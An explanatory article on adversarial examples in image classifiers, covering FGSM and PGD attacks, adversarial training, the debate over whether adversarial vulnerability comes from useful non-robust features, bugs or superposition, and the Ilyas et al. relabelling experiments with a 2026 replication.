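# Whether Neural Networks Need Their Adversarial Vulnerability to Be Accurate, and Whether It Can Be Moved into Hidden Activations

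## Background: adversarial examples, accuracy and activations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would see no relevant difference. Typically, an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to notice, and a neural network that correctly named the object in the original gives the altered copy a different label, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found such a change for every network they studied and every image they tried. In one series of altered pictures, they got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label every one an ostrich.

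Random noise does far less harm than a deliberate attack. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified about half correctly. Deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy to zero. The weakness therefore lies in particular directions of change, and researchers have since disagreed about what those directions are. Some think attacks alter patterns that the network needs to classify ordinary pictures well, so it cannot be accurate without being vulnerable. Others think the weakness is a separate defect that better training could remove without reducing accuracy. A further question is whether training against attacks removes the weakness or only moves it from the input to the network's internal values.

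### How an attacker finds the change

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a benchmark dataset with ten classes such as dog, cat and plane, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The network uses these numbers to compute a score for each class. A loss function then turns the scores and the correct label into a single number, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. In ordinary training, an algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights (how the loss would change if each weight rose a little) and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. The sign of each entry shows whether making that colour value slightly brighter or slightly darker would raise the loss.

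Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this idea to build a simple attack called the fast gradient sign method. It changes every input value once, by the same small amount ε, in the direction that raises the loss. In their best-known example, the attack makes the network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why many tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every value by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though each value still changes by only ε. For a CIFAR-10 picture and an ε of 8/255, the shift is about 96m, as much as if 96 inputs with average-sized weights had each gone from fully dark to fully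 bright.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make, measured by a norm, which is a rule for calculating the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single value. Standard image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so the smallest step the file can record is 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every red, green and blue value by up to eight steps, so a value of 128 may end up anywhere from 120 to 136. Under the ℓ2 norm, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line distance. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.7, so budgets under different norms cannot be compared directly.

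A budget also has to be small because the definition of an adversarial example assumes that the correct label has not changed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than half the range can turn any picture uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

Their standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps where the fast gradient sign method takes a single one:

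1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Where a value has moved further than ε from the original, set it back to the edge of the budget. Where it has left the range from 0 to 1, set it back to the end of the range.
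4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times and keep the final image.

Setting the values back is the "projection". The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. The attacker can also aim for a particular wrong answer by taking steps that lower the loss for that class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used typical settings of ten steps of 2/255 each, with a budget of 8/255. Four steps are enough to take a value to the edge of the budget, and the other six let the attacker correct the direction as the gradient changes.

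### Two kinds of accuracy, and training against attacks

Standard accuracy is a network's accuracy on unmodified test data from its training distribution. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs the network still labels correctly when an attacker may change each one within a stated budget. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists both figures for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An ordinarily trained network listed there has a standard accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The top-ranked network in April 2026 had a standard accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

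Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and trying further attacks can lower it but never raise it. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and adds results from stronger attacks where someone has found them. One network on the list has a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack, but only 7.40% after more attempts from new starting points.

The networks near the top of the ranking owe most of their resistance to adversarial training, that is, training on inputs that an algorithm attacks as training goes along, so that the network learns to resist those attacks. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as one problem inside another. For N training images and a budget of ε under the ℓ∞ norm, it reads:

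$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta)$$

Here θ is the network's weights, xᵢ is one of the images, yᵢ is its correct label, δᵢ is the perturbation of that image, and L is the loss. The condition under the maximum keeps the perturbation within the budget. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss. The trainer chooses weights in the outer minimisation to keep the average loss low under these perturbations. Ordinary training minimises the same expression without the maximum.

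In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current network on a batch of images, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images under their original labels. The next batch needs fresh attacks because the weights have changed. These attacks require a lot of computation. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps on CIFAR-10, which meant computing seven gradients with respect to the pixels before every weight update.

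If the loss were low for every δ within the budget, no permitted attack could succeed. PGD finds a good candidate for the worst δ but does not rule out a worse one. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but allowed that rare, isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. Any such guarantee also covers only changes within the budget.

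### The data manifold and activation space

An input is in distribution if it is the kind that the process behind the training data would produce, and off distribution otherwise. Most lists of 3,072 numbers are far off the distribution of CIFAR-10, and values picked at random almost always give coloured static. Natural pictures differ from one another in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows, such as in the object's pose or the light that falls on it. Researchers therefore often assume that natural inputs lie near a much lower-dimensional set, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible inputs. A picture of a dog moves along the manifold if the dog's head turns a little, but adding faint static moves the picture off it.

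Several accounts place adversarial examples off the manifold of natural images or in low-probability regions of it. Szegedy and colleagues described low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the classifier to a Potemkin village because it is convincing on natural data but fails at points that do not occur in that data. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes all real images as lying on a tiny manifold, and adversarial examples as "pseudo-images" just off it.

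Both sides agree that an attacked picture is off distribution in the sense that no camera would have produced exactly those pixels. They disagree about whether the direction of the change has anything to do with how natural pictures of one class differ from those of another. Nakkiran illustrates this with an attack that changes a network's label for a picture from dog to plane. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so part of the gradient may make the picture slightly bluer, which is a weak but real sign of a plane. The rest of the gradient may be a random-looking component that points off the manifold and carries no such sign. PGD moves the picture along both components at once.

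Similar distinctions apply inside the network. A neural network computes in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives from the previous layer into a new list of numbers, its activations. Szegedy and colleagues write φ(x) for the activations that an image x produces in a given layer. A layer's activation space is the space of all values that its units could take. One of the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained, a classifier of handwritten digits, has a layer of 1,024 units, so that layer's activation space has 1,024 dimensions, and each image produces one point in it. The images have only 784 pixels, so the activations they produce can fill at most a 784-dimensional part of that space. No image produces the remaining points.

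The last hidden layer matters most for the dispute. The network ends in a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) treats those activations as the features on which the network bases its answer. An attacker who changes pixels can change these activations only indirectly, to values that some permitted image produces. An experimenter with access to the network can also change any layer's activations directly. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013, when they trained a small network on adversarial examples for each layer's outputs.

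### Two possible worlds

Ilyas and colleagues claimed that adversarial vulnerability is a direct result of models' sensitivity to patterns that generalise well, meaning they also predict the label on new data. In a reply published the same year, Nakkiran described the alternatives as two possible worlds, a formulation he credited to Ilyas and his co-authors.

In World 1, attackers exploit directions that are irrelevant to classification, and the direction could be almost anything. The classifier behaves badly on inputs that are not natural images, so the attacker supplies such an input. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the simple example of a classifier that puts a large weight on a quantity that doesn't help it classify natural images. If that quantity stays near zero on natural images, the weight does no harm there, and standard accuracy is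 high. But an attacker can push the answer either way by making the quantity slightly positive or slightly negative.

In World 2, attackers exploit directions that carry real information about the class. A perturbation that makes a network mistake a dog for a cat contains a faint pattern that also helps the network recognise real cats, even if people cannot see the connection. Since the pattern is in the data and not peculiar to one network, other networks trained to tell cats from dogs have probably learned it too, so the same perturbation should often fool them. Such a pattern is a useful non-robust feature, which predicts the label on ordinary data but stops doing so under a small attack. A "feature" here is any function that turns an input into a number.

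The feature hypothesis is that adversarial examples alter non-robust features on which standard accuracy depends. The bug hypothesis is that they exploit behaviour that plays no part in accuracy on ordinary data. Both can be true of the same network, for different attacks or for different parts of one perturbation. Nakkiran argued that the two are not mutually exclusive, and Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. A later proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so changing one feature can disturb others.

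If accuracy depends on the vulnerability, removing it makes a network less accurate on ordinary pictures, because the network loses whatever the fragile patterns contributed. Otherwise, a developer could in principle remove the vulnerability without losing accuracy, or move it somewhere harmless, such as a part of activation space that no input can reach. Engstrom and colleagues called World 1 "good news" because robustness might then come from building better models with fewer bugs, for example by reducing overfitting, the fitting of accidents in the training data. In World 2 such repairs would leave the vulnerability in place. The question also matters to people who expect no attacker. According to the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a network that appears to recognise birds may have learned a strange set of images that leaves out many obvious birds and includes many obvious non-birds.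 Most experiments on the question use image classifiers, and applying their results to language models requires a separate argument.

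## What it would mean for adversarial examples to be necessary

The claim that a network needs its vulnerability may mean only that attacks change patterns that help predict the label, or it may mean that no classifier could be as accurate without the vulnerability. Evidence for the first claim does little to support the second, which is stronger, so the terms need exact definitions before an experiment can count for or against either.

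### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues work with two classes, so the label y is either +1 or −1. A feature f is any real-valued function of the input x, such as how furry an animal looks or how bright one pixel is. They shift and scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data, so that multiplying a feature by a constant cannot make it seem more informative.

A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

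$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so the average measures how well they agree. The next definition adds an attacker, who may choose any perturbation δ from a permitted set Δ(x). A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

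The infimum is the lowest agreement the attacker can cause for that input. A useful non-robust feature's average agreement with the label is clearly above zero on ordinary data but below zero under attack.

In a made-up dataset, the left and right halves of every picture are different shades of grey. In type A, the left half has a brightness of 0.51 and the right half 0.49. In type B, the shades are swapped. The labels +1 and −1 are equally common. Of the pictures labelled +1, 80% are type A, and of those labelled −1, 80% are type B.

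Let d be the brightness of the left half minus that of the right half, which is either +0.02 or −0.02. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is 0.02, so the scaled feature is f = d/0.02, which equals +1 on type A and −1 on type B. Its usefulness is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can brighten one half by ε and darken the other by ε. This moves d by 2ε and f by 100ε, always against the label, so the robust usefulness is 0.6 − 100ε. The last column below gives the accuracy of a rule that outputs +1 when f is positive and −1 when it is negative.

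| Budget ε | Robust usefulness of f | Accuracy of the rule under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0.60 | 80% |
| 1/255 | 0.21 | 80% |
| 2/255 | −0.18 | 80% |
| 3/255 | −0.58 | 0% |
| 8/255 | −2.54 | 0% |

The same feature is robust at 1/255 and non-robust at 2/255, so a feature is fragile only relative to an attacker's budget. The rule still works at 2/255 because it uses only the sign of the difference between the halves, and the attacker can shrink that difference from 0.02 to about 0.004 but cannot reverse it. The feature counts as non-robust anyway because the definition averages the feature's value, which is not quite the same as measuring accuracy.

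Ordinary training does not discourage the use of such a feature. In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier adds up weighted features and takes the sign of the total. The ordinary loss rewards features only for being useful, while the loss used in adversarial training also penalises fragility.

### Sensitivity and reliance

A network is sensitive to a direction if moving an input along that direction changes the network's output. It relies on the direction if removing the information there lowers its accuracy on ordinary data. A successful attack shows that the network is sensitive to a direction, but not that the network relies on it. Engstrom and colleagues used this distinction in 2019 to explain the difference between World 1 and World 2.

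Adding a strip with a brightness of exactly 0.5 along the bottom of every grey picture gives a numerical version of their World 1 example, the heavily weighted but useless quantity. Let q be the strip's brightness minus 0.5, and suppose a network scores pictures by f + 1000q. On ordinary pictures q is zero, so the network is right 80% of the time. An attacker who changes the strip's brightness by 1/255 shifts the score by about 3.9, which outweighs an f of +1 or −1. The network is extremely sensitive to the strip but does not rely on it, since deleting 1000q would leave its accuracy at exactly 80%.

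A network can also rely on something that small attacks hardly affect. Suppose type A pictures have a black border and type B pictures have a white one. A network that uses only the border to tell them apart relies on it completely, but changing each pixel by 8/255 can't turn black into white.

To test whether a network relies on a pattern, an experimenter can replace the pattern with its average value and test the same network again. Retraining after the replacement instead tests whether a network can do without the pattern. Removing patterns one at a time can understate how much a network relies on them, because different patterns may carry the same information. For example, a network that adds up the evidence from the grey halves and from the border loses no accuracy when the experimenter removes either one, but its accuracy drops to 50% when both are gone.

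### Goh's mixed feature

The phrase "useful non-robust feature" suggests a single pattern that is both predictive and fragile. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that the definition also covers something quite different. He considered linear features, which are weighted sums of the input values with weights a. For these, with inputs centred on zero, robust usefulness splits into two terms:

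$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term is the ordinary usefulness. In the second, ‖a‖_* is how far an attacker can push the weighted sum per unit of budget, and ‖a‖_Σ is that sum's standard deviation over the data. For an ℓ∞ budget, ‖a‖_* is the sum of the absolute weights. In the grey pictures, ‖a‖_* is 2 and ‖a‖_Σ is 0.02, which gives the factor of 100 used above. A feature is fragile when an attacker can move it far relative to its natural variation.

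Goh applied the formula to pictures of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. He used the singular vectors of the data as features. These are a standard set of patterns, ordered by how much the pictures vary along each. The fine-grained patterns were both less robust and less useful, and no single pattern stood out as useful but non-robust. He then combined patterns in two ways to build features that were useful but non-robust.

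Many fragile patterns that are each barely useful can add up to a useful feature. For example, a hundred patterns with a usefulness of 0.1 each together make a feature with a usefulness of about 0.7, if they vary independently within each class. Every pattern contributes to the prediction and is open to attack. Goh considered this construction the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

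The other way is to mix a robust pattern that predicts the label with a fragile pattern that doesn't. Suppose the robust pattern r has a usefulness of 0.8 and an attacker can shift it by only 0.1. The fragile pattern u is unrelated to r and to the label, and the attacker can shift it by 5. If the two depend on different pixels, the attacker can shift both at once. The mixed feature, scaled to unit variance, is (r + u)/√2. Its usefulness is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57, and its robust usefulness is 0.57 − 5.1/√2, or about −3.0.

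The mixture meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, although its fragile part is unrelated to the label. A network that used r alone would have a feature that is both more useful (0.8 instead of 0.57) and robust (0.7 instead of −3.0), so removing the vulnerability improves accuracy here. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calls such features "contaminated".

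Nakkiran objected more broadly that the definition is vacuous because every data distribution has useful non-robust features by this definition. For any robust feature, there is a fragile one that agrees with it on all the data. The strip in the grey pictures provides an example. The feature f + 1000q equals f on every ordinary picture, so its usefulness is also 0.6, but its robust usefulness at a budget of 1/255 is about −3.7. The definition therefore counts this arrangement, which was used above as an example of a bug, as a useful non-robust feature.

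Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that their experiments with relabelled pictures rule them out as the explanation for standard attacks. That seems a fair reply, though it means their argument depends on the experiments rather than the definition. Goh regarded finding a definition that separates the two constructions as an open problem.

### Four senses of "necessary"

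The claim that adversarial vulnerability is necessary for accuracy can mean at least four things, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The patterns that attacks change are predictive on ordinary data.
2. A particular network relies on those patterns for its accuracy.
3. Networks trained by present methods cannot match that accuracy without those patterns.
4. No classifier of any kind can match that accuracy without them.

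None of these claims implies the next. In the pictures that have both grey halves and a border, the halves are predictive, but a network that uses only the border does not rely on them. Engstrom and colleagues note that a dataset may contain predictive fragile features that some models don't learn, since some features may be learnable only by certain architectures. This qualifies a stronger remark by Ilyas and colleagues in the original paper, that the mere existence of such features is enough to keep vulnerability an issue unless training explicitly discourages their use. Whether it is enough depends on which features ordinary training picks up.

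One network's reliance on certain patterns does not show that other networks need them. If a network has learned only the grey halves, its accuracy falls to 50% when an experimenter removes them. A second network, trained on the same pictures, could use the border to reach 80% accuracy and would resist an attack of 8/255.

A suitable classifier may exist even if current training methods fail to find it. If the plain border were replaced with a row of black and white squares, with an even number of black squares on type A and an odd number on type B, a short program could count the black squares and reach 80% accuracy without being vulnerable to small changes. But if no current training method found the counting rule, trained networks would still need the grey halves. Human vision suggests that the difference between which classifiers exist and which ones training can find matters in practice.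 An adversarial example by definition leaves a person's answer unchanged, so wherever people are at least as accurate as the network, human vision is already an accurate classifier that resists those particular perturbations.

The strongest claim can still be true of some datasets. One example is the grey pictures with no border, with a budget of 3/255. An attacker can turn either type into the same uniform grey picture by changing every pixel by 0.01, which is about 2.6/255. A classifier has to give that grey picture a single label, so if it labels types A and B differently, as it must to reach 80% accuracy, the attack succeeds against one of them. A classifier with 80% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 40% robust accuracy, while one that always answers +1 gets 50% on both measures. At a budget of 1/255 the conflict disappears. A published theorem establishes a similar conflict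 for another artificial dataset, but this doesn't settle whether photographs are like either one.

### What the three hypotheses predict

Unlike the other two hypotheses, superposition locates the weakness in the overlap between feature directions in a crowded layer. Because of this overlap, the network's estimate of one feature includes a little of the others. The errors stay small on ordinary inputs, which activate few features at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly and make the errors add up.

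In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. On their account, the same feature can be robust in a network that represents it at right angles to the directions that determine the answer, and fragile in a network where it overlaps with them. Under the feature hypothesis, fragility is instead a property of the pattern in the data.

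The table gives what each hypothesis predicts if it explains most of the vulnerability.

| Test | Feature hypothesis | Bug hypothesis | Superposition hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new network on perturbations alone, then test it on ordinary pictures | Accuracy well above chance | Accuracy no better than chance | Accuracy above chance, if the perturbations contain parts of useful features |
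| Try the same perturbation on other networks | It often works | It rarely works, unless the networks share the defect | It works on networks that arrange their features in a similar way |
| Remove the vulnerability and measure standard accuracy | Accuracy falls, unless robust patterns supply the same information | Accuracy stays the same or rises | Accuracy falls in a network of fixed size |
| Give the network more capacity for the same task | Vulnerability remains | No single prediction, because it depends on the cause of the defect | Vulnerability falls if there are fewer features per dimension |

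In the training test, an experimenter trains a new network on a dataset in which only the perturbations connect the pictures with their labels. Under the bug hypothesis, the network would learn to depend on a quantity that carries no information about ordinary pictures. Gorton and Lewis expect it to succeed on ordinary pictures, because they think attacks combine pieces of useful computations. This is the loosest prediction in the table, because the new network would have to gain something from that combination even if its own features overlapped differently. Success would be evidence against a pure bug hypothesis, but it wouldn't show whether the features hypothesis or the superposition hypothesis is correct.

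Under the feature hypothesis, attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile patterns. Transfer alone would not refute the bug hypothesis, because although a bug peculiar to one network should not transfer, a flaw in a common training method could produce the same bug in many networks. Stevinson and colleagues use a linear model to show why superposition also predicts transfer. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, the same changes to the input are the best attacks on both, because the attack depends only on the lengths of the directions and the angles between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) connects the arrangement of feature directions to the data. If correlations between features largely determine which directions overlap, networks trained on similar data should share weaknesses.

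The same paper predicts that robust networks will perform worse, because they have to give up superposition and so represent fewer features. Gorton and Lewis call this trade-off "fundamental and unavoidable" if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. That wording is too strong for the general question, since the argument concerns networks of a given size. A network large enough to give every feature its own dimension would not face this trade-off, so the argument does not rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

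The feature and superposition hypotheses therefore differ most clearly in what they predict for larger networks. Under the feature hypothesis, a larger network trained on the same data still gains accuracy from fragile patterns, so there is no reason to expect the vulnerability to go away. If superposition is the cause, widening a layer should reduce the vulnerability as long as the number of features stays the same. But the network may use the new dimensions to represent more features, which could leave the crowding and the vulnerability unchanged. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that the effect of adversarial training on superposition also depends on the network's capacity and the complexity of the task. A fair test would have to keep the task fixed and estimate the number of features, because a layer's width alone does not show how crowded it is.

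The bug hypothesis covers too many kinds of defect to make a single prediction about how a network's capacity affects its vulnerability. If the defect is overfitting, a larger network may fit more chance patterns in the training data and become more vulnerable, and more data should help. If the defect is superposition, more data may not help. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that even with unlimited data, the best network of a fixed size may still pack its features together and remain open to attack.

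## Training on adversarial examples alone

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to recognise ordinary pictures from perturbations alone. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish. They built four training sets, two of attacked pictures with changed labels and two of pictures altered until a network's internal activations matched those for a different picture. They trained a new network on each set, with no attacks during training, and tested it on unmodified pictures with the correct labels.

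### Attacked pictures with new labels

Ilyas and colleagues started with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a common type of image classifier with 50 layers. They then put every training picture, such as a photograph of a dog, through three steps:

1. Choose a target class. For the dataset called D_rand, draw it at random from the ten classes, so the dog's target might be cat. For D_det (short for "deterministic"), take the next class in CIFAR-10's fixed list. Frog comes after dog, so every dog's target is frog.
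2. Run PGD against the trained network, changing the dog's pixels to lower the loss for the target class. The budget is 0.5 under the ℓ2 norm, with 100 steps of size 0.1.
3. Save the altered picture with the target class as its label.

A budget of 0.5, spread evenly over all 3,072 values, changes each value by about 2.3 steps out of 255, so the picture still looks like the same dog. About nine in ten labels in D_rand, and all the labels in D_det, look wrong to a person.

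In D_rand, dogs are spread evenly over all ten labels, so seeing a dog doesn't help predict the label. In D_det, each image is labeled with the class that comes after its visible class in the list, so every dog is labeled frog. A dog's ears and legs do predict the label, but the rule is wrong for ordinary pictures. A network that learned it would call every dog in the test set a frog and every deer a dog.

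In the notation used for useful features, the aim for D_det was:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_{\mathrm{det}}}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right]\;\begin{cases}>0 & \text{if } f \text{ is useful but non-robust on ordinary data}\\ <0 & \text{if } f \text{ is robustly useful on ordinary data}\end{cases}$$

For D_rand, the second value should be about zero rather than negative. Ilyas and colleagues could only approximate these conditions, because nobody has a list of all the robust and non-robust features in a photograph.

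### Pictures with matched activations

For the other two datasets, the dog picture x supplies a label and a set of activations, and another training picture, chosen at random, supplies the starting pixels. Suppose it is a ship. If g(x) stands for the activations in the network's last hidden layer, an algorithm changes the ship's pixels to find

$$\min_{x_r}\; \|\,g(x_r)-g(x)\,\|_2$$

This takes 1,000 steps of gradient descent. The result can differ from the ship by any amount, as long as every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. The final picture x_r goes into the dataset with the label dog.

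How the picture looks depends on the network that supplies g. Small pixel changes hardly affect the answers of an adversarially trained network, and matching its activations usually turns the ship into something that looks like a dog. These pictures make up the "robust" dataset. An ordinary network produces the "non-robust" dataset, in which the picture still looks more like the ship but is labeled dog.

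Because the starting picture is chosen at random, whatever remains of the ship is unrelated to the label, so only the features that the network computes in g should predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the algorithm leaves all other features unchanged while it adjusts the pixels.

### The results in 2019 and 2026

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated all four CIFAR-10 experiments. The table gives the standard accuracy of the new networks in both studies. Guessing would give 10%.

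| Training set | What happened to the dog picture | Ilyas and colleagues, 2019 | Crawford and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 | Unchanged, with the label dog | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| D_rand | Still looks like a dog, with a random label | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| D_det | Still looks like a dog, with the label frog | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Non-robust dataset | Its activations are in a picture that looks like a ship, with the label dog | 87.7% | 81.5% |
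| Robust dataset | Its activations are in a picture that looks like a dog, with the label dog | 85.4% | 84.5% |

Networks trained only on mislabelled pictures still classified correctly labelled ones far better than chance, so the main finding held up. The result for D_det fell by about ten percentage points, more than any other. In D_det, a network can use either the perturbations or the visible objects to fit the training labels. Differences in training may affect how much it learns from each, which might explain the larger drop.

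Ilyas and colleagues also found the effect on Restricted ImageNet, where accuracy was 87.9% after training on D_rand, 64.4% after training on D_det, and 96.6% after ordinary training. To check that they had not tuned their networks to the CIFAR-10 test pictures, they used CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where accuracy was 55% after training on D_rand and 44% after training on D_det.

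Ilyas and colleagues used the robust dataset to test whether changing the data alone could make ordinary training produce a robust network. This partly worked. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, the resulting network had a robust accuracy of 48.2%, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original pictures and 0.8% for one trained on the non-robust dataset. They concluded that vulnerability depends on the data as well as on the training method.

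But the adversarially trained network that had supplied the activations was much more robust than the new network, with a robust accuracy of 82.5% at the same budget. Part of the gap arose because the altered training pictures differ slightly from ordinary ones. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked the new network on new pictures altered in the same way, its robust accuracy was 62.5%.

Crawford and colleagues found a larger gap under the ℓ∞ norm. Their network trained on the robust dataset had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, the budget that RobustBench uses. Their adversarially trained network still had 61.6% at 8/255. They attribute the low robustness to non-robust features reappearing during training, which leaves open whether anyone can separate robust from non-robust features in a dataset.

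### Why chance accuracy was the expected result

If the perturbations carried no information about the class, the new network would learn to rely on something like the strip in the grey pictures, which is the same in every ordinary picture. Engstrom and colleagues argue that such a network would not generalise to ordinary data, so its accuracy there should be no better than chance.

On D_det the expected accuracy is even lower, because anything the network learns from the visible objects makes it wrong on ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues checked which rule their networks had learned by also scoring them on a test set whose labels they had shifted along the class list in the same way, so the right answer for a dog was frog. The network trained on D_det scored 16.2% on this test set and 43.7% on the ordinary one. It had mostly learned to connect perturbations with their target classes,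 even though the visible objects predicted the training labels perfectly.

For comparison, another version of D_det used perturbations made by attacking an adversarially trained network. Attacks within the same budget seldom change such a network's prediction, so the perturbations should contain little that predicts the target class. The network trained on this version scored 5.8% on ordinary test labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, which label dogs as frogs, for example. The procedure therefore fails when the perturbations come from a network without the usual vulnerability.

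The D_det result also rules out one way the definition of a useful non-robust feature could mislead. Goh's mixed feature combined a robust pattern that predicts the label with a fragile pattern that does not. Engstrom and colleagues point out that an attack on this feature would reverse only the fragile pattern. The robust pattern would still indicate the original class, but the image would now have a different label, so a network trained on such images would fail on ordinary pictures. If a network trained on D_det classifies ordinary pictures accurately, the attack has changed a pattern that is itself predictive.

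### Robust patterns that leak into D_rand

The D_rand result has another possible explanation. PGD makes whatever changes lower the loss, and these can slightly alter robust features. Goh (2019) suggested in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the new network might be learning from these faint robust cues.

A small example from the reply by Engstrom and colleagues shows how this can work. Suppose a feature equals +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. The feature is robust, since the attacker cannot come close to reversing its sign. With random target labels, the attacked pictures have four possible values:

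| Original picture | Target label | Feature after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 1.1 |
| Dog | Cat | −0.9 |
| Cat | Dog | 0.9 |
| Dog | Dog | −1.1 |

The feature averages +0.1 over pictures labelled cat and −0.1 over those labelled dog. A linear classifier fitted to these values gives the feature a small positive weight. On ordinary pictures, where the feature is +1 or −1, this classifier is right every time. So even a very faint leak can produce high accuracy on ordinary data without any non-robust features.

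The same leak would have the opposite effect in D_det. With two classes, every cat would be labeled dog and have a feature value of 0.9, and every dog would be labeled cat and have a feature value of −0.9. The classifier would give the feature a negative weight and get every ordinary picture wrong.

To measure the leak, Goh trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and took its ten weighted sums of pixels, one for each class, as features. Because these features are linear, he could prove that they were robust within an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on D_rand using only these ten features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images. The same procedure with D_det gave 6.81%, below the 10% expected by chance.

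Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. But his features came from CIFAR-10, for which the total on D_rand is 63.3%, so the leak may explain more of the result than his comparison suggests. He also regarded 23.5% as a weak lower bound, because a deep robust network might extract more than ten linear features do. However, he proved robustness only for half the budget Ilyas and colleagues used to build the datasets, and some of his features may not be robust at the full budget.

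A result from Ilyas and colleagues also fits his finding. They built D_rand by attacking an adversarially trained network, and a new network trained on it still reached 25.2% accuracy, although those perturbations should contain few predictive non-robust features.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted that robust features can leak into D_rand and said this was one of the main reasons they created D_det. Goh agreed that D_det was on "stronger footing" and that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy there. The evidence for the feature hypothesis therefore rests on the lower figures of 43.7% and 33.4%, because robust and non-robust features both contribute to the 63.3% for D_rand in unknown proportions.

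### Does the new network just copy the old one?

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raises an objection that also applies to D_det. The dataset was made using the original network, so it contains information about that network. Training on it may be an indirect form of distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an existing one from its outputs.

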